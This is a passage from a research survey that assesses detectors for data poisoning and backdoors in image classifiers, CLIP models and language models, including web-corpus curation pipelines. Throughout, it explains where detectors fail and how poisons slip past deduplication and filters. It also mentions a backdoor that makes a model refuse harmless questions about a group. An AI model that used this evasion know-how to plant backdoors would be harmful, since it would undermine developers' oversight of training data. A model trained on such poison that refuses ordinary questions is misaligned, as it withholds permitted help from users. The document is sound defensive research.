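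SPECTRE deals with natural variation by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. Suppose the clean images vary a lot in one direction and very little in another, and the poisons differ from them only in the second. When a defender divides the values in each direction by how much the clean images vary in it, the poisons' shift stands out.

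Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the clean data, which records how much the data vary in every direction, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned images. The ordinary covariance of that mixture includes the variation added by the poisons, so whitening with it also shrinks the poisons' shift away from the clean images. Robust covariance estimation limits this effect by dropping samples more extreme than a normal distribution would produce and recalculating the covariance until no such samples remain. In one test with 125 poisons, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust estimate.

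After whitening, the data are closer to the spiked covariance model, so the number of poisons needed should grow more slowly with the dataset. But the covariance is hard to estimate. The theorem behind the robust estimate assumes that the clean data are normally distributed and requires at least on the order of *d*²/ε² samples, where *d* is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of poisoned samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 5 percent poison, *d*²/ε² is nearly 7 billion, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore reduce the number of dimensions first. Even with 20 dimensions, *d*²/ε² is 160,000, so the evidence for SPECTRE comes from its experiments, not the theorem.

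In the last step, Hayase and colleagues score each image with a weighted mixture of two measures. One is based on total distance from the centre, which can miss poisons that differ in only a few directions. The other is based on a single direction and can miss poisons that differ in several. In a test with 250 poisons, scoring by total distance alone left 69 in place, scoring by the single direction alone left 97, and the mixture left 30.

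In the single-pixel attack, SPECTRE failed only with 15 poisons, when the backdoor did not work either. It also found all 62 poisons in each of three clean-label attacks. Its results were less consistent when the poisoned images did not all have the same mark. With 125 such poisons, it found between 0 and 122, depending on the two classes involved. When the poisons were dogs labelled as cats, it removed only one, and the attack still succeeded 67 percent of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

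SPECTRE's success also depends on the dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies poison in small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones, tested SPECTRE on the poisoned class alone. SPECTRE separated out the poisoned samples for a dataset of house-number photographs, but not for CIFAR-10 or another set of everyday photographs.

### What is missing in a web corpus

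All three detectors depend on labels to search one small class at a time. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisons make up 0.5 percent of all the images but 5 percent of the poisoned class. Web text has no such labels, and the captions of web images are free text. Even if an auditor sorted a billion documents by subject into 1,000 equal groups, and all 250 poisons fell into the same group, they would make up only one in 4,000 of its documents. By the formula above, k-means would then need a shift of about 50σ to separate them from the clean documents.

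Labels also help detectors because a wrong label conflicts with the image's content. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poisoned image's activations stay close to those of its true class, which the network has learned to tell apart from the labelled class. A document used to train next-word prediction has no separate label to conflict with its content.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also need a bound on the poisoning rate. If a defender somehow knew that a billion documents contained 250 poisons, deleting 1.5 times that number would remove the 375 highest-scoring documents, which would help only if most of the poisons were among them. A more cautious defender might allow for a rate of 1 percent and delete 15 million documents. This could remove poisons with much less extreme scores, but it would also remove much of the long tail, and at most one in 60,000 deleted documents would be a poison.

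Finally, the detectors need a representation in which the poisons stand out. In these tests, it came from a network that had already learned the backdoor. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier twice costs little, but training a large language model once just to clean its data would double one of the developer's biggest costs. A smaller model would cost less, but it may not learn the same backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, smaller models were harder to poison at the same rate.

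### Detection at lower poisoning rates

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, compare detectors by how much they depend on the poisoning rate. They classify spectral signatures and SPECTRE as fully dependent and activation clustering as partly dependent. Their own detector, Telltale, needs neither a known poisoning rate nor a set of clean samples.

Telltale records the network's loss (the size of its error) on every training sample during each pass through the dataset. It keeps the losses recorded after the network has largely stopped improving, compresses them, and separates their slow and fast fluctuations. A clustering algorithm then flags samples whose fluctuations differ from the rest. This algorithm does not have to produce two clusters, which matters when the dataset contains no poison. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means set to two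 clusters, k-means flagged 51 percent of a clean dataset.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns follow from the published rates, assuming 50,000 images in total.

| Poisoning rate | Poisons | Recall | False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 99.5% | 0.17% | 81 | 97% |
| 1% | 500 | 99.0% | 0.21% | 104 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 98.3% | 0.22% | 109 | 69% |
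| 0.05% | 25 | 96.0% | 0.61% | 305 | 7% |
| No poison | 0 | – | 1.24% | 620 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues describe Telltale as independent of the poisoning rate. This is nearly true of its recall, but its precision falls from 97 to 7 percent. The attack and network also differ between the rows. The top three used a visible patch and one type of network, while the test at 0.05 percent used a clean-label attack and another network. Still, Telltale flagged more images in the clean dataset than in the one with 25 poisons, so an auditor could not tell from the number of flags whether the data contained poison.

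If the recall and false positive rate measured at a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent held for 250 poisons in a billion samples, about one in 25,000 flagged samples would be a poison. The method would also be hard to apply to pretraining text. In the test at 0.05 percent, the network was trained on the images for 400 passes, and Telltale used the losses from the 378th pass onwards. A language model that is trained on a document only once produces a single loss for it, so there are no fluctuations to analyse.

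Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two detectors that need clean reference images, ASSET and CT. In the clean-label test, ASSET found 91 percent of the poisons and CT found 12 percent. For a backdoor that worked only on images from one class, CT found 97 percent of the poisons, while ASSET found 73 percent and also flagged 38 percent of the clean images. On a dataset with no poison, ASSET flagged 37 percent of the images. A defender who does not know the type of attack therefore cannot choose between the two detectors by their best results.

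### Poisons that do not separate

Some attacks defeat these methods even when the poison is common. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, added 100 poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger to 800 clean images of the same class, so more than a tenth of the class was poisoned. They then removed the 135 images with the highest spectral signature scores. Choosing 135 images at random would have removed 15 of the poisoned images on average.

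The detector caught no poisons in eight of the ten pairs of classes. It caught 8 in one of the remaining pairs and 55 in the other. The attack worked well. On average, networks trained on clean data recognised 99 percent of the attacked class's images that carried the trigger, while networks trained on poisoned data recognised only 44 percent.

Saha and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to the lack of separation between clean and poisoned images in the representation. Their training method may have contributed. They retrained only the final layer of a network that others had trained on clean photographs, so training on the poisoned images could not strengthen the poison's signal in the earlier layers. Tran and colleagues' method relies on that strengthening.

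These detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that a network trained on poisoned data will give clean and poisoned samples clearly different representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that this holds for a wide range of known attacks, but they also show with counterexamples that a backdoor can work without it. A detector that has caught every known attack may therefore miss one designed to evade it.

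### Triggers and natural features

Methods from robust statistics can find planted samples when the clean data follow a known type of distribution, such as the normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without such a description, nothing in the dataset distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature, whichever detector is used.

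Their examples come from ImageNet. When they added hats to some of the cat pictures, the trained network tended to label anything with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible and had correct labels. But the unaltered dataset also has features that work this way. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet label it "tennis ball". A detector that flagged the hats because they strongly influence the network's output would have the same grounds for flagging the tennis balls, which no attacker planted.

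Every detector therefore has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. Besides latent separability, Khaddaj and colleagues identify three common assumptions:

- **The trigger has a particular form**, such as a small patch. A detector based on this can miss larger or more natural triggers, including the hats.
- **Poisoned samples do not help the network with clean ones.** Some clean-label poisons violate this.
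- **Features that occur in many samples are enough for good accuracy.** A developer could then ignore any feature with fewer samples than an attacker might plant. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real datasets and cite Feldman's work on the long tail.

Their alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any property that an image either has or lacks. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly *k* of its training images had it. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the label given in the dataset. The images used for this measurement are not in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

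*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, grouped the networks by how many marked images their half contained, and estimated *g*(*k*) for each group. Their detector, based on this idea, uses an approximation that needs less computation and flags the images that contain the strongest feature. They prove guarantees for detection under their assumption and report that the detector works against a range of standard attacks.

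One argument for assuming that a trigger is the strongest feature in a dataset is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. This makes sense if the defender wants to limit what an attacker could exploit. It is less useful to an auditor looking for planted data, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature.

Very rare poisons can satisfy the assumption, because a feature's strength depends on the number of examples, not their share of the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so each added document in that range must have had a considerable effect on average. But rare natural features can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, for which one more picture quickly improves accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found hundreds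 of test images in CIFAR-100 for which a single training image made a large difference. A web corpus has far more rare subjects, and some may well be stronger features than the trigger.

The measurement also depends on how many poisons the training subsets contain. A random half of a dataset with 500 poisons will nearly always contain between about 215 and 285 of them. If 100 are enough for the network to learn the backdoor, adding one more in that range may change little, and the trigger will appear weak. Smaller subsets could reveal the steeper rise in the backdoor's effect at lower poison counts, but a defender who does not know how many poisons the dataset contains would have to try several sizes. For a language model, each size would require many training runs on different parts of the corpus.

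## Tests of detectors on web-collected images and text

Detectors built for labelled images search one class at a time, but web data have no classes. Several of these detectors also miss a larger share of the poisoned samples when those samples are rarer. Huang and colleagues showed that detection is still possible under both conditions. On 2.3 million captioned web images, of which 0.01 percent were poisoned, their best detectors reached an AUC of 0.9986 without using labels.

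The images came from CC3M, a public collection of web pictures and captions. About 230 of them had a small black-and-white patch and a caption about bananas. The team trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, on the whole collection. The model then classified every test picture with the patch as a banana, an attack success rate of 100 percent.

### How a local outlier detector works

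The best detectors in this experiment were local outlier detectors, which came from general data mining rather than research on poisoning. They compare each sample with its nearest neighbours instead of with the average of the whole dataset. This suits web data because the clean samples form many different groups that no single average describes.

Huang and colleagues train a model on the untrusted dataset. They then draw random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs, compute the model's representations of them, and measure how far each image lies from the other images and captions in its batch. The simplest score is k-dist, the distance from a sample to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. With *k* set to 16, an image scores high if fewer than 16 other points lie close to it.

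A clean picture of an unusual subject may also have few close neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, allows for this by dividing a sample's k-dist by the k-dist of each of its neighbours and taking the average:

SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) × Σ k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*),

where *q* is the sample and the sum runs over its *k* nearest neighbours *o*. Suppose a poisoned image has a k-dist of 1.2 and its neighbours each have a k-dist of 0.6. Its SLOF is 2. A clean image in a thinly populated region might also have a k-dist of 1.2, but its neighbours would have similar values, so its SLOF would be about 1. In practice, this correction made little difference to the patch attack, for which k-dist alone reached an AUC of 0.9975.

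Two methods designed specifically to find backdoors did worse. Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that produces the same model output, reached an AUC of 0.97 and took 11 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the local detectors. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which treats samples with unusually low loss as suspicious, reached only 0.28, which means it usually ranked a poisoned sample as less suspicious than a clean one.

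### Why random batches help

Images with the same trigger get similar representations, so the poisons form a group away from the clean images. In a search of the whole collection, the 16 nearest neighbours of each of the 230 poisons could all be other poisons, so it might look like an ordinary member of a small group.

Random batches separate the poisoned samples from one another. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned samples on average. About four out of five poisoned samples are the only one in their batch, so their nearest neighbours are all clean and relatively far away. Batches also save computing time, because the detector compares each image with a few thousand points instead of millions.

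With this method, a lower poisoning rate leaves each poisoned sample more isolated. If 250 of a billion samples were poisoned, a poisoned sample would share its batch with another about one time in 2,000. The variance-based detectors behave in the opposite way.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the poisoning rate by using the same patch to poison between 0.01 and 10 percent of the pairs. The second column is calculated from the batch size.

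| Poisoning rate | Average number of poisons per batch | AUC of k-dist | AUC of SLOF | AUC of local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |

SLOF failed only when poisons became very common, and increasing *k* from 16 to 256 restored its AUC to 0.9999. Isolation cannot fully explain its success. At a rate of 5 percent, each batch holds about 100 poisons, so all 16 of a poison's nearest neighbours could be other poisons, yet both k-dist and SLOF still worked almost perfectly. The poisons must therefore have been further from each other than clean images usually are from their neighbours.

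The score in the last column, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a sample. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, nearly all the poisons scored higher than the clean images, but at 1 percent nearly all scored lower. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate would not know which end of the ranking to inspect.

### Costs and weak cases

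At the threshold that catches 95 percent of the patch poisons, SLOF also flags 0.25 percent of the clean images. In a collection of 2.3 million images, that is about 5,700 clean images and 220 poisons, so one flagged image in 27 is poisoned. This is a very good result when poisons are so rare.

A developer can also delete the highest-scoring samples without reviewing them. Removing 1 percent of the collection was enough to stop the patch attack, which meant discarding about 23,000 pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones. Other triggers required removing 5 to 10 percent. After the team removed 10 percent and trained a new model, most attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time or less, but two still succeeded 10 and 15 percent of the time.

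Deleting a tenth of the data did little harm. In the patch experiment, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0 to 16.2 percent. Many of the deleted pairs were useless for training anyway, such as a placeholder for an unavailable image paired with the original image's caption.

Like the detectors for labelled images, this detector needs a model that has already been trained on the poisoned data. Training the model took about 100 GPU-hours for each attack, while the search took about one. For CC12M, a larger collection, training took about 400 GPU-hours.

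Detection also depends on the model. The results above used ResNet-50, an established image network. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides a picture into small squares and processes them together. Clean-label poisons, which had the patch but a correct caption, were hard to find with this network. At a poisoning rate of 0.07 percent, SLOF reached an AUC of only 0.71, and catching 95 percent of the poisons meant flagging 79 percent of the clean images.

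The backdoor worked in only 19 percent of tests on the vision transformer, so the network may not have learned enough about the trigger to make the poisons stand out. With ResNet-50, the same attack succeeded 95 percent of the time and SLOF reached an AUC of 0.97. But attack success does not explain every difference between the networks, because a patch attack at a 0.1 percent poisoning rate worked almost perfectly on the transformer, and SLOF still had to flag 23 percent of the clean images to find 95 percent of the poisons. Huang and colleagues suggest searching for poisons with ResNet-50 and then training any other network on the cleaned data.

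Results also varied between collections. For the patch at 0.01 percent, SLOF's AUC was 0.995 on CC12M and 0.937 on RedCaps, another collection of web images. For clean-label poisons, it was about 0.89 on both. The lower scores still reflect good rankings of millions of images, but an auditor would have to check many more clean images than in the best case.

### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in the original CC3M, to which they had added no poison, by outlier score and looked through the top-ranked ones. Besides the placeholders, they noticed similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about number-shaped candles. CC3M contained 798 of these pictures, or about 0.03 percent of the dataset.

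The team suspected that these pictures acted as a backdoor. To test this, they searched for an image pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. The pattern they recovered from their own model worked on 92 percent of ImageNet test images, and the one they recovered from a public model that other developers had trained on CC12M worked on 99 percent.

This kind of search might find a strong pattern for any caption, even if the model has no backdoor. To check, the team ran it twice for a caption about a great white shark, and the resulting patterns worked on only 45 and 13 percent of images. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake while the shark searches started from random values. But the difference is large, and the repeated pictures and caption may explain it.

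There is no sign that anyone planted the cake images, and Huang and colleagues describe the backdoor as unintentional. They found it without knowing the trigger, the caption or the number of images, so a search of real web data can uncover a small group of images that strongly affects a model. But they could not tell from the outlier scores alone that the group mattered, and had to notice the repetition by eye and then test the model.

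### TraceGuard

Local outlier detectors look for samples that seem unusual to a trained model. An attacker can make each poisoned sample look ordinary, but for the attack to succeed, the samples must together push the model towards the same behaviour. *TraceGuard* instead looks for signs of this shared influence before training.

The argument begins with a measure *J* of how strongly a model shows the attacker's behaviour. For the attack to succeed, the poisons must raise *J* by at least some amount κ. Let ε be the poisoning rate, and let *I*(*z*) be the combined influence of the poisons that share a pattern *z*, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase. If there are *m* such patterns, then at least one must satisfy

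*I*(*z*) ≥ (κ − |*R*|) / (ε*m*),

where *R* covers interactions and errors in the approximation, and is smaller than κ. The formula suggests that rarer poisons need more influence, so it might seem that they should be easier to find.

The influence of poisoned samples depends on the training process as well as on the samples themselves. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents still worked when the poisoning rate fell by a factor of about 20, although nobody had made the documents stronger. A filter applied before training would have detected no difference in the documents themselves.

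TraceGuard therefore uses indirect signs. It represents images and texts with existing models, which do not have to train on the suspicious data, and calculates six features:

- Two measures of neighbour support show whether similar images have similar texts and whether similar texts have similar images.
- Neighbour disagreement compares the samples reached by going first to a sample's image neighbours and then to their text neighbours with those reached in the opposite order.
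- The support gap shows how much less similar a sample's neighbours are in the other medium than in the one used to find them.
- Text-span frequency measures how often the sample's most common short phrase appears in the corpus.
- Erasure gain measures whether deleting one phrase makes the text more like those of similar images.

No single feature works for every attack, and harmless samples can also have extreme values. TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings, counts how many rankings place each sample in the top 10 percent, and uses the counts to choose an initial set of samples to remove. It then adjusts the set by looking for uncommon phrases that many samples in the set share, or for a sharp drop in the feature values.

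In an experiment with five attacks, researchers kept the poisoning rate constant and varied each attack's strength. The most informative features moved further from their clean values as the attacks grew stronger. A standard measure of how well an image matches its caption detected at most 13 percent of the poisons when it flagged 5 percent of the clean samples.

TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4 percent at a false positive rate of 5.4 percent, and its recall never fell below 90 percent across the 19 configurations. After filtering and training, the attack success rate or an equivalent measure was at most 1 percent in 13 of the 19. The next best filter, which uses a vision-language model to check whether images and texts match, had an average recall of 47 percent and flagged 23 percent of the clean samples.

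Huang and colleagues' detector averaged only 7.4 percent recall in the same comparison. For the patch backdoor, it found 4.8 percent of the poisons while flagging 5 percent of the clean samples, about what random selection would achieve. In its developers' own tests, it had reached an AUC of 0.9986. One possible reason for the gap is that the comparison used 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million, so the model may not have learned the trigger well enough to separate the poisons. The gap also suggests that a detector's results in its developers' tests may not carry over to a different setup.

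#### When TraceGuard fails

The researchers varied the poisoning rate for several attacks. With the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard found all of the poisons at a poisoning rate of 20 percent, but none at the four nonzero rates tested below 5 percent. It still deleted 10 percent of each corpus at those lower rates, so random deletion would have removed more poisons.

This failure at low poisoning rates may have more than one cause. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ poison, even though the published removal figures imply a poisoning rate of only about 0.3 percent. The rate experiment used newly drawn samples, so the difference may come from the rest of the corpus as well as from the number of poisons.

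Tests with several attacks in one corpus support the same conclusion. When the corpus contained BadCLIP++ and three other attacks, at 0.15 percent each, TraceGuard found at least 90 percent of the poisons from the other three but less than 1 percent of those from BadCLIP++. When the corpus contained only BadCLIP++ and the patch attack, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but less than 5 percent of the patch poisons. It can therefore find poisons at rates well below 1 percent, but a defender cannot predict which ones it will miss.

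Some of its rules may still work poorly at much lower poisoning rates. Its smallest initial set is 1 percent of the corpus. If poisons make up 0.01 percent of the corpus and all rank at the top, they still fill only a hundredth of that set. A phrase found only in the poisons may then be too rare in the set to count as a shared pattern. A sharp drop in the feature values could still isolate the poisons, but only if few clean samples had similar values.

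TraceGuard also removes data from corpora that contain no poison. It deleted 5 to 10 percent of each single-source corpus and 20 percent of a corpus that mixed four sources. In the mixed corpus, it removed 41 percent of the samples from CC3M but only 6 percent of those from another source. Such deletions can change the balance of a dataset considerably.

High recall does not guarantee a safe model either. TraceGuard found 91 percent of the poisons from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack success rate was 93 percent before filtering and 94 percent afterwards. In a separate check, the researchers removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had found and kept all the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they also removed the poisons it had missed, the success rate fell below 2 percent, so the missed 9 percent had been enough for the attack to work.

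The choice of representation can matter as much as the filter. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons with one version of CLIP but only 1 percent with another. The same change of model raised recall on a different attack from zero to nearly 100 percent. Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked could sometimes avoid it, but for two of the three attacks tested, the changes that hid the poisons best also made them much less effective.

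### Perplexity and loss filters for text

Many tests of text filters use fine-tuning datasets, which contain thousands of samples rather than billions. The poisoning rates are also high, usually 1 percent or more. Both conditions should make detection easier, yet several common filters failed.

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to score poisoned and clean inputs from three datasets. In two of the datasets, the trigger was a topic, so the attacker did not have to alter the input text. The team also tested a filter that flags answers with high loss, calculated after the model had gone through the poisoned data twice.

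| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUC of perplexity filter | AUC of loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 5% | 25 | 21 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Tweets | 10% | 233 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Requests that resemble harmful ones | 2% | 92 | 35 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones. At a threshold that flagged up to 5 percent of the clean samples, the perplexity filter found 2.8 percent of the poisons in the exam questions and none in the other two datasets. The loss filter did worse, probably because the poisoned answers followed a simple rule that the model learned quickly.

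The filters would have excellent AUCs if they flagged low scores instead of high ones. Reversing the loss filter would give 0.97 for the exam questions and 1.00 for the other two datasets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. However, Anti-Backdoor Learning already flags low loss, and in Huang and colleagues' patch experiment it ranked most poisons as less suspicious than the clean images. A defender would therefore have to know in advance which direction works against the attack, or flag both high and low scores and accept more false positives.

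In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) taught a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group of people. Poisons made up 1 percent of 10,000 training samples. When the team removed the half of the data with the highest loss, they removed 48 percent of the poisons, almost the same share as random deletion would have. Removing the half with the lowest loss would not have helped much either.

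Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to refuse requests during safety training. The poisoned answers were therefore not hard to predict, and only the choice of which questions to refuse was new. A loss filter can miss an attack that reuses a familiar behaviour.

### Anomaly detectors, language-model judges and human reviewers

A detector can also be designed to learn what normal text looks like. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, using poisons that made a model more likely to reveal other people's contributions to its training data. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 2 percent. They applied three anomaly detectors to the instructions, the responses, and both together, flagging the most unusual 2 percent each time.

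Five of the nine combinations found no poisons. The best result came from CVDD, a method that learns several patterns of normal text and measures how far each sample departs from them. When applied to the responses, it found 39 percent of the poisons, and 37 percent of the samples it flagged were poisoned. It found none when applied to the instructions, and 14 percent when applied to both together.

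Furukawa and Oprea also asked a language model to judge whether each sample suited the task, answered the request and respected safety and privacy. The model found 4 percent of the poisons, and fewer than 2 percent of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Random selection would have done slightly better. Each poison was a request for a practice question on some topic, followed by a sensible question, so little looked wrong when the samples were judged one at a time.

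The poisoned samples may have been more suspicious as a group than individually. The researchers removed duplicate texts before running each detector. One detector's published precision and recall imply that only about five different poisoned instructions remained, so the attacker had reused a few instructions many times. Counting repeated instructions might have revealed the poisons, although ordinary datasets contain repetition too.

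Human reviewers can face the same difficulty with images. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data at a rate of 2 percent. Such data consist of pairs of images and a record of which one people preferred, and developers use them to adjust image generators to human taste. The poisoned images looked normal and matched their descriptions, but a neural network represented them as if they contained something else.

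Three people reviewed each of 120 poisoned pairs and flagged only one by combined judgement. The best of six statistical detectors measured how far an image's representation lay from the average, taking into account how much clean images vary in each direction. It reached an AUC of 0.81, but found only 6 percent of the poisons when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean pairs, and 24 percent when it wrongly flagged 5 percent. Duan and colleagues caution that the detector may have done this well partly because the poisoned and clean images came from different image generators.

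### Rarity and plausibility

A detector can fail because poisons are rare or because they look like clean samples. The two problems often occur together, but a simple form of the base-rate calculation separates them:

poisons per clean sample among the flags = (poisons / clean samples) × (recall / false positive rate).

The first factor on the right depends only on how rare the poisons are. The second is a ratio that measures how much better the detector is than chance. A ratio of 1 means the detector flags poisons and clean samples at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. The table gives this ratio for some of the tests above. The false positive rates for CVDD and the language-model judge are estimates from their published precision and recall.

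| Detector and type of poison | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOF, patch, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 95% | 0.25% | 380 |
| SLOF, clean-label images, ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95% | 11% | 8.5 |
| SLOF, clean-label images, vision transformer | 0.07% | 95% | 79% | 1.2 |
| CVDD, text responses | 2% | 39% | 1.3% | 30 |
| Distance from average, preference images | 2% | 6.4% | 1% | 6.4 |
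| High loss, refusals | 1% | 48% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Language-model judge, practice questions | 2% | 4% | 5% | 0.9 |
| High perplexity, exam questions | 5% | 2.8% | 5% | 0.6 |

The last three filters failed because the poisoned samples were plausible, and these filters would be just as uninformative if half the dataset were poisoned. Wu and colleagues calculated their AUC figures from equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and the perplexity filter still failed.

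A GPT-2 perplexity filter and a language model used as a judge both score each sample separately. Making the poisons rarer would not change those scores, so the failures at poisoning rates of 2 to 10 percent should carry over to lower rates. Loss filters are less predictable because the model trains on the poisons before it scores them. With fewer poisons, it may learn their pattern more slowly, and the poisons' losses could rise or fall.

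*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data remained effective after filtering, even when the defender knew how the attack worked.

SLOF separated images poisoned with the patch from clean ones very well. Its precision was low only because there were 10,000 clean images for every poisoned one. If it still flagged poisoned samples at 380 times the rate of clean ones among a billion samples containing 250 poisons, about one flag in 10,500 would be correct. For CVDD, it would be about one in 130,000.

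The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted would probably be closer to this second situation, because a perplexity filter should give their random tokens high scores. Finding them would then depend on how many clean documents scored equally high.

The distinction affects what an auditor should do next. If a detector ranks poisons highly but also flags many clean samples, a second check of the flagged samples can help, as when Huang and colleagues found the cakes by looking through their highest-ranked images. If the poisons look plausible, reading samples one at a time is unlikely to reveal them, so the auditor has to look for patterns across samples, such as an instruction or caption that recurs too often.

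## What real pipelines and audits check, and what they have found

In most tests of detectors, researchers add poison to a dataset that is otherwise ready for training. A poisoned page on the real web can harm a model only if a crawler visits it and it then gets through the curation pipeline, which discards most of what crawlers collect.

### A curation pipeline, step by step

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one pipeline in unusual detail. The resulting corpus, Dolma 3, comes mostly from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl taken from 2013 to 2024. The snapshots contain 252.6 billion documents, many of them duplicates. Software extracts the main text from each page's HTML before the other steps. The last column of the table gives each step's likely effect on a few hundred well-written poisoned documents, all different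 from one another.

| Step | What it removes | Amount removed | Effect on such poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address list | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% of all documents | Only on listed sites |
| Length rules | Very short or very long documents | 40.4% | Little |
| Symbol rules | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% | Little |
| Repetition rules | Documents that repeat themselves | 12.5% | Little |
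| Line rules | Boilerplate such as "items in cart", and pages with little else | 2.8% | Little |
| Language identification | Text that is not in English | 2.4% | None on English text |
| Sentence rules | Documents with many odd sentences | 3.7% | Little |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 67% of the remainder | None |
| Near-duplicate removal | Almost identical copies | 23% of the remainder | None |
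| Passage deduplication | Long passages that recur | 14% of the remaining text | Only on shared passages |
| Quality selection | The lowest-scoring 40% in each topic | 40% of the remainder | Some, depending on their scores |

The first seven steps removed about 85 percent of the documents, and deduplication cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Other developers use similar steps. *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous", and the pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which starts from 245 billion raw pages, also uses rules, deduplication and quality classifiers.

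A URL filter catches a poisoned page only if someone has already reported the site or the URL contains a suspicious word. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the URL. *CuraWeb* (2026), another Common Crawl pipeline, removed 5.5 percent of its documents with such a blocklist, compared with 0.9 percent for Dolma 3. Part of the difference may come from the order of the steps, since CuraWeb had already removed exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

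Deduplication is the step most likely to catch a careless attacker. To find near-copies, software breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens and compares the resulting sets. For documents with sets *A* and *B*, the measure is the Jaccard similarity:

*J* = (number of sequences in both *A* and *B*) / (number of sequences in *A* or *B*).

The Dolma 3 team looked for pairs of documents with a similarity of at least about 0.8. Two long documents that share only a trigger phrase have a similarity close to zero, so this step would not have removed the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, each of which had different random text. It would, however, remove most of a batch of near-identical pages. The team ran the comparison separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so if 250 near-identical poisoned documents were spread evenly over those parts, about 32 would remain, one in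 each part. That is well below the 100 that failed to install the gibberish backdoor.

The quality classifier is a small, fast model trained to distinguish examples of good text, including questions with clear answers, from ordinary web text. The developers use its scores to discard the lowest 40 percent of documents in each topic and repeat the best ones up to seven times in the training data. A poisoned document with a high score would reach the model several times. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, also repeats some documents after deduplication. It is unclear whether seven copies of one poisoned document have as much effect as seven different ones, because the poisons in the 250-document experiment all differed.

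Safety filters mostly target content other than poisoned samples. For web pages, the documented steps in Dolma 3 target adult sites and spam. *K2-V2* (2025) also removes personal information from web text. For its collection of academic PDFs, the Dolma 3 team used a language model to check the first page of about 156 million documents for personal data, and removed 4.9 percent of them. A developer can evidently have a language model check part of every document in a fairly large collection, if they know what to ask it to look for.

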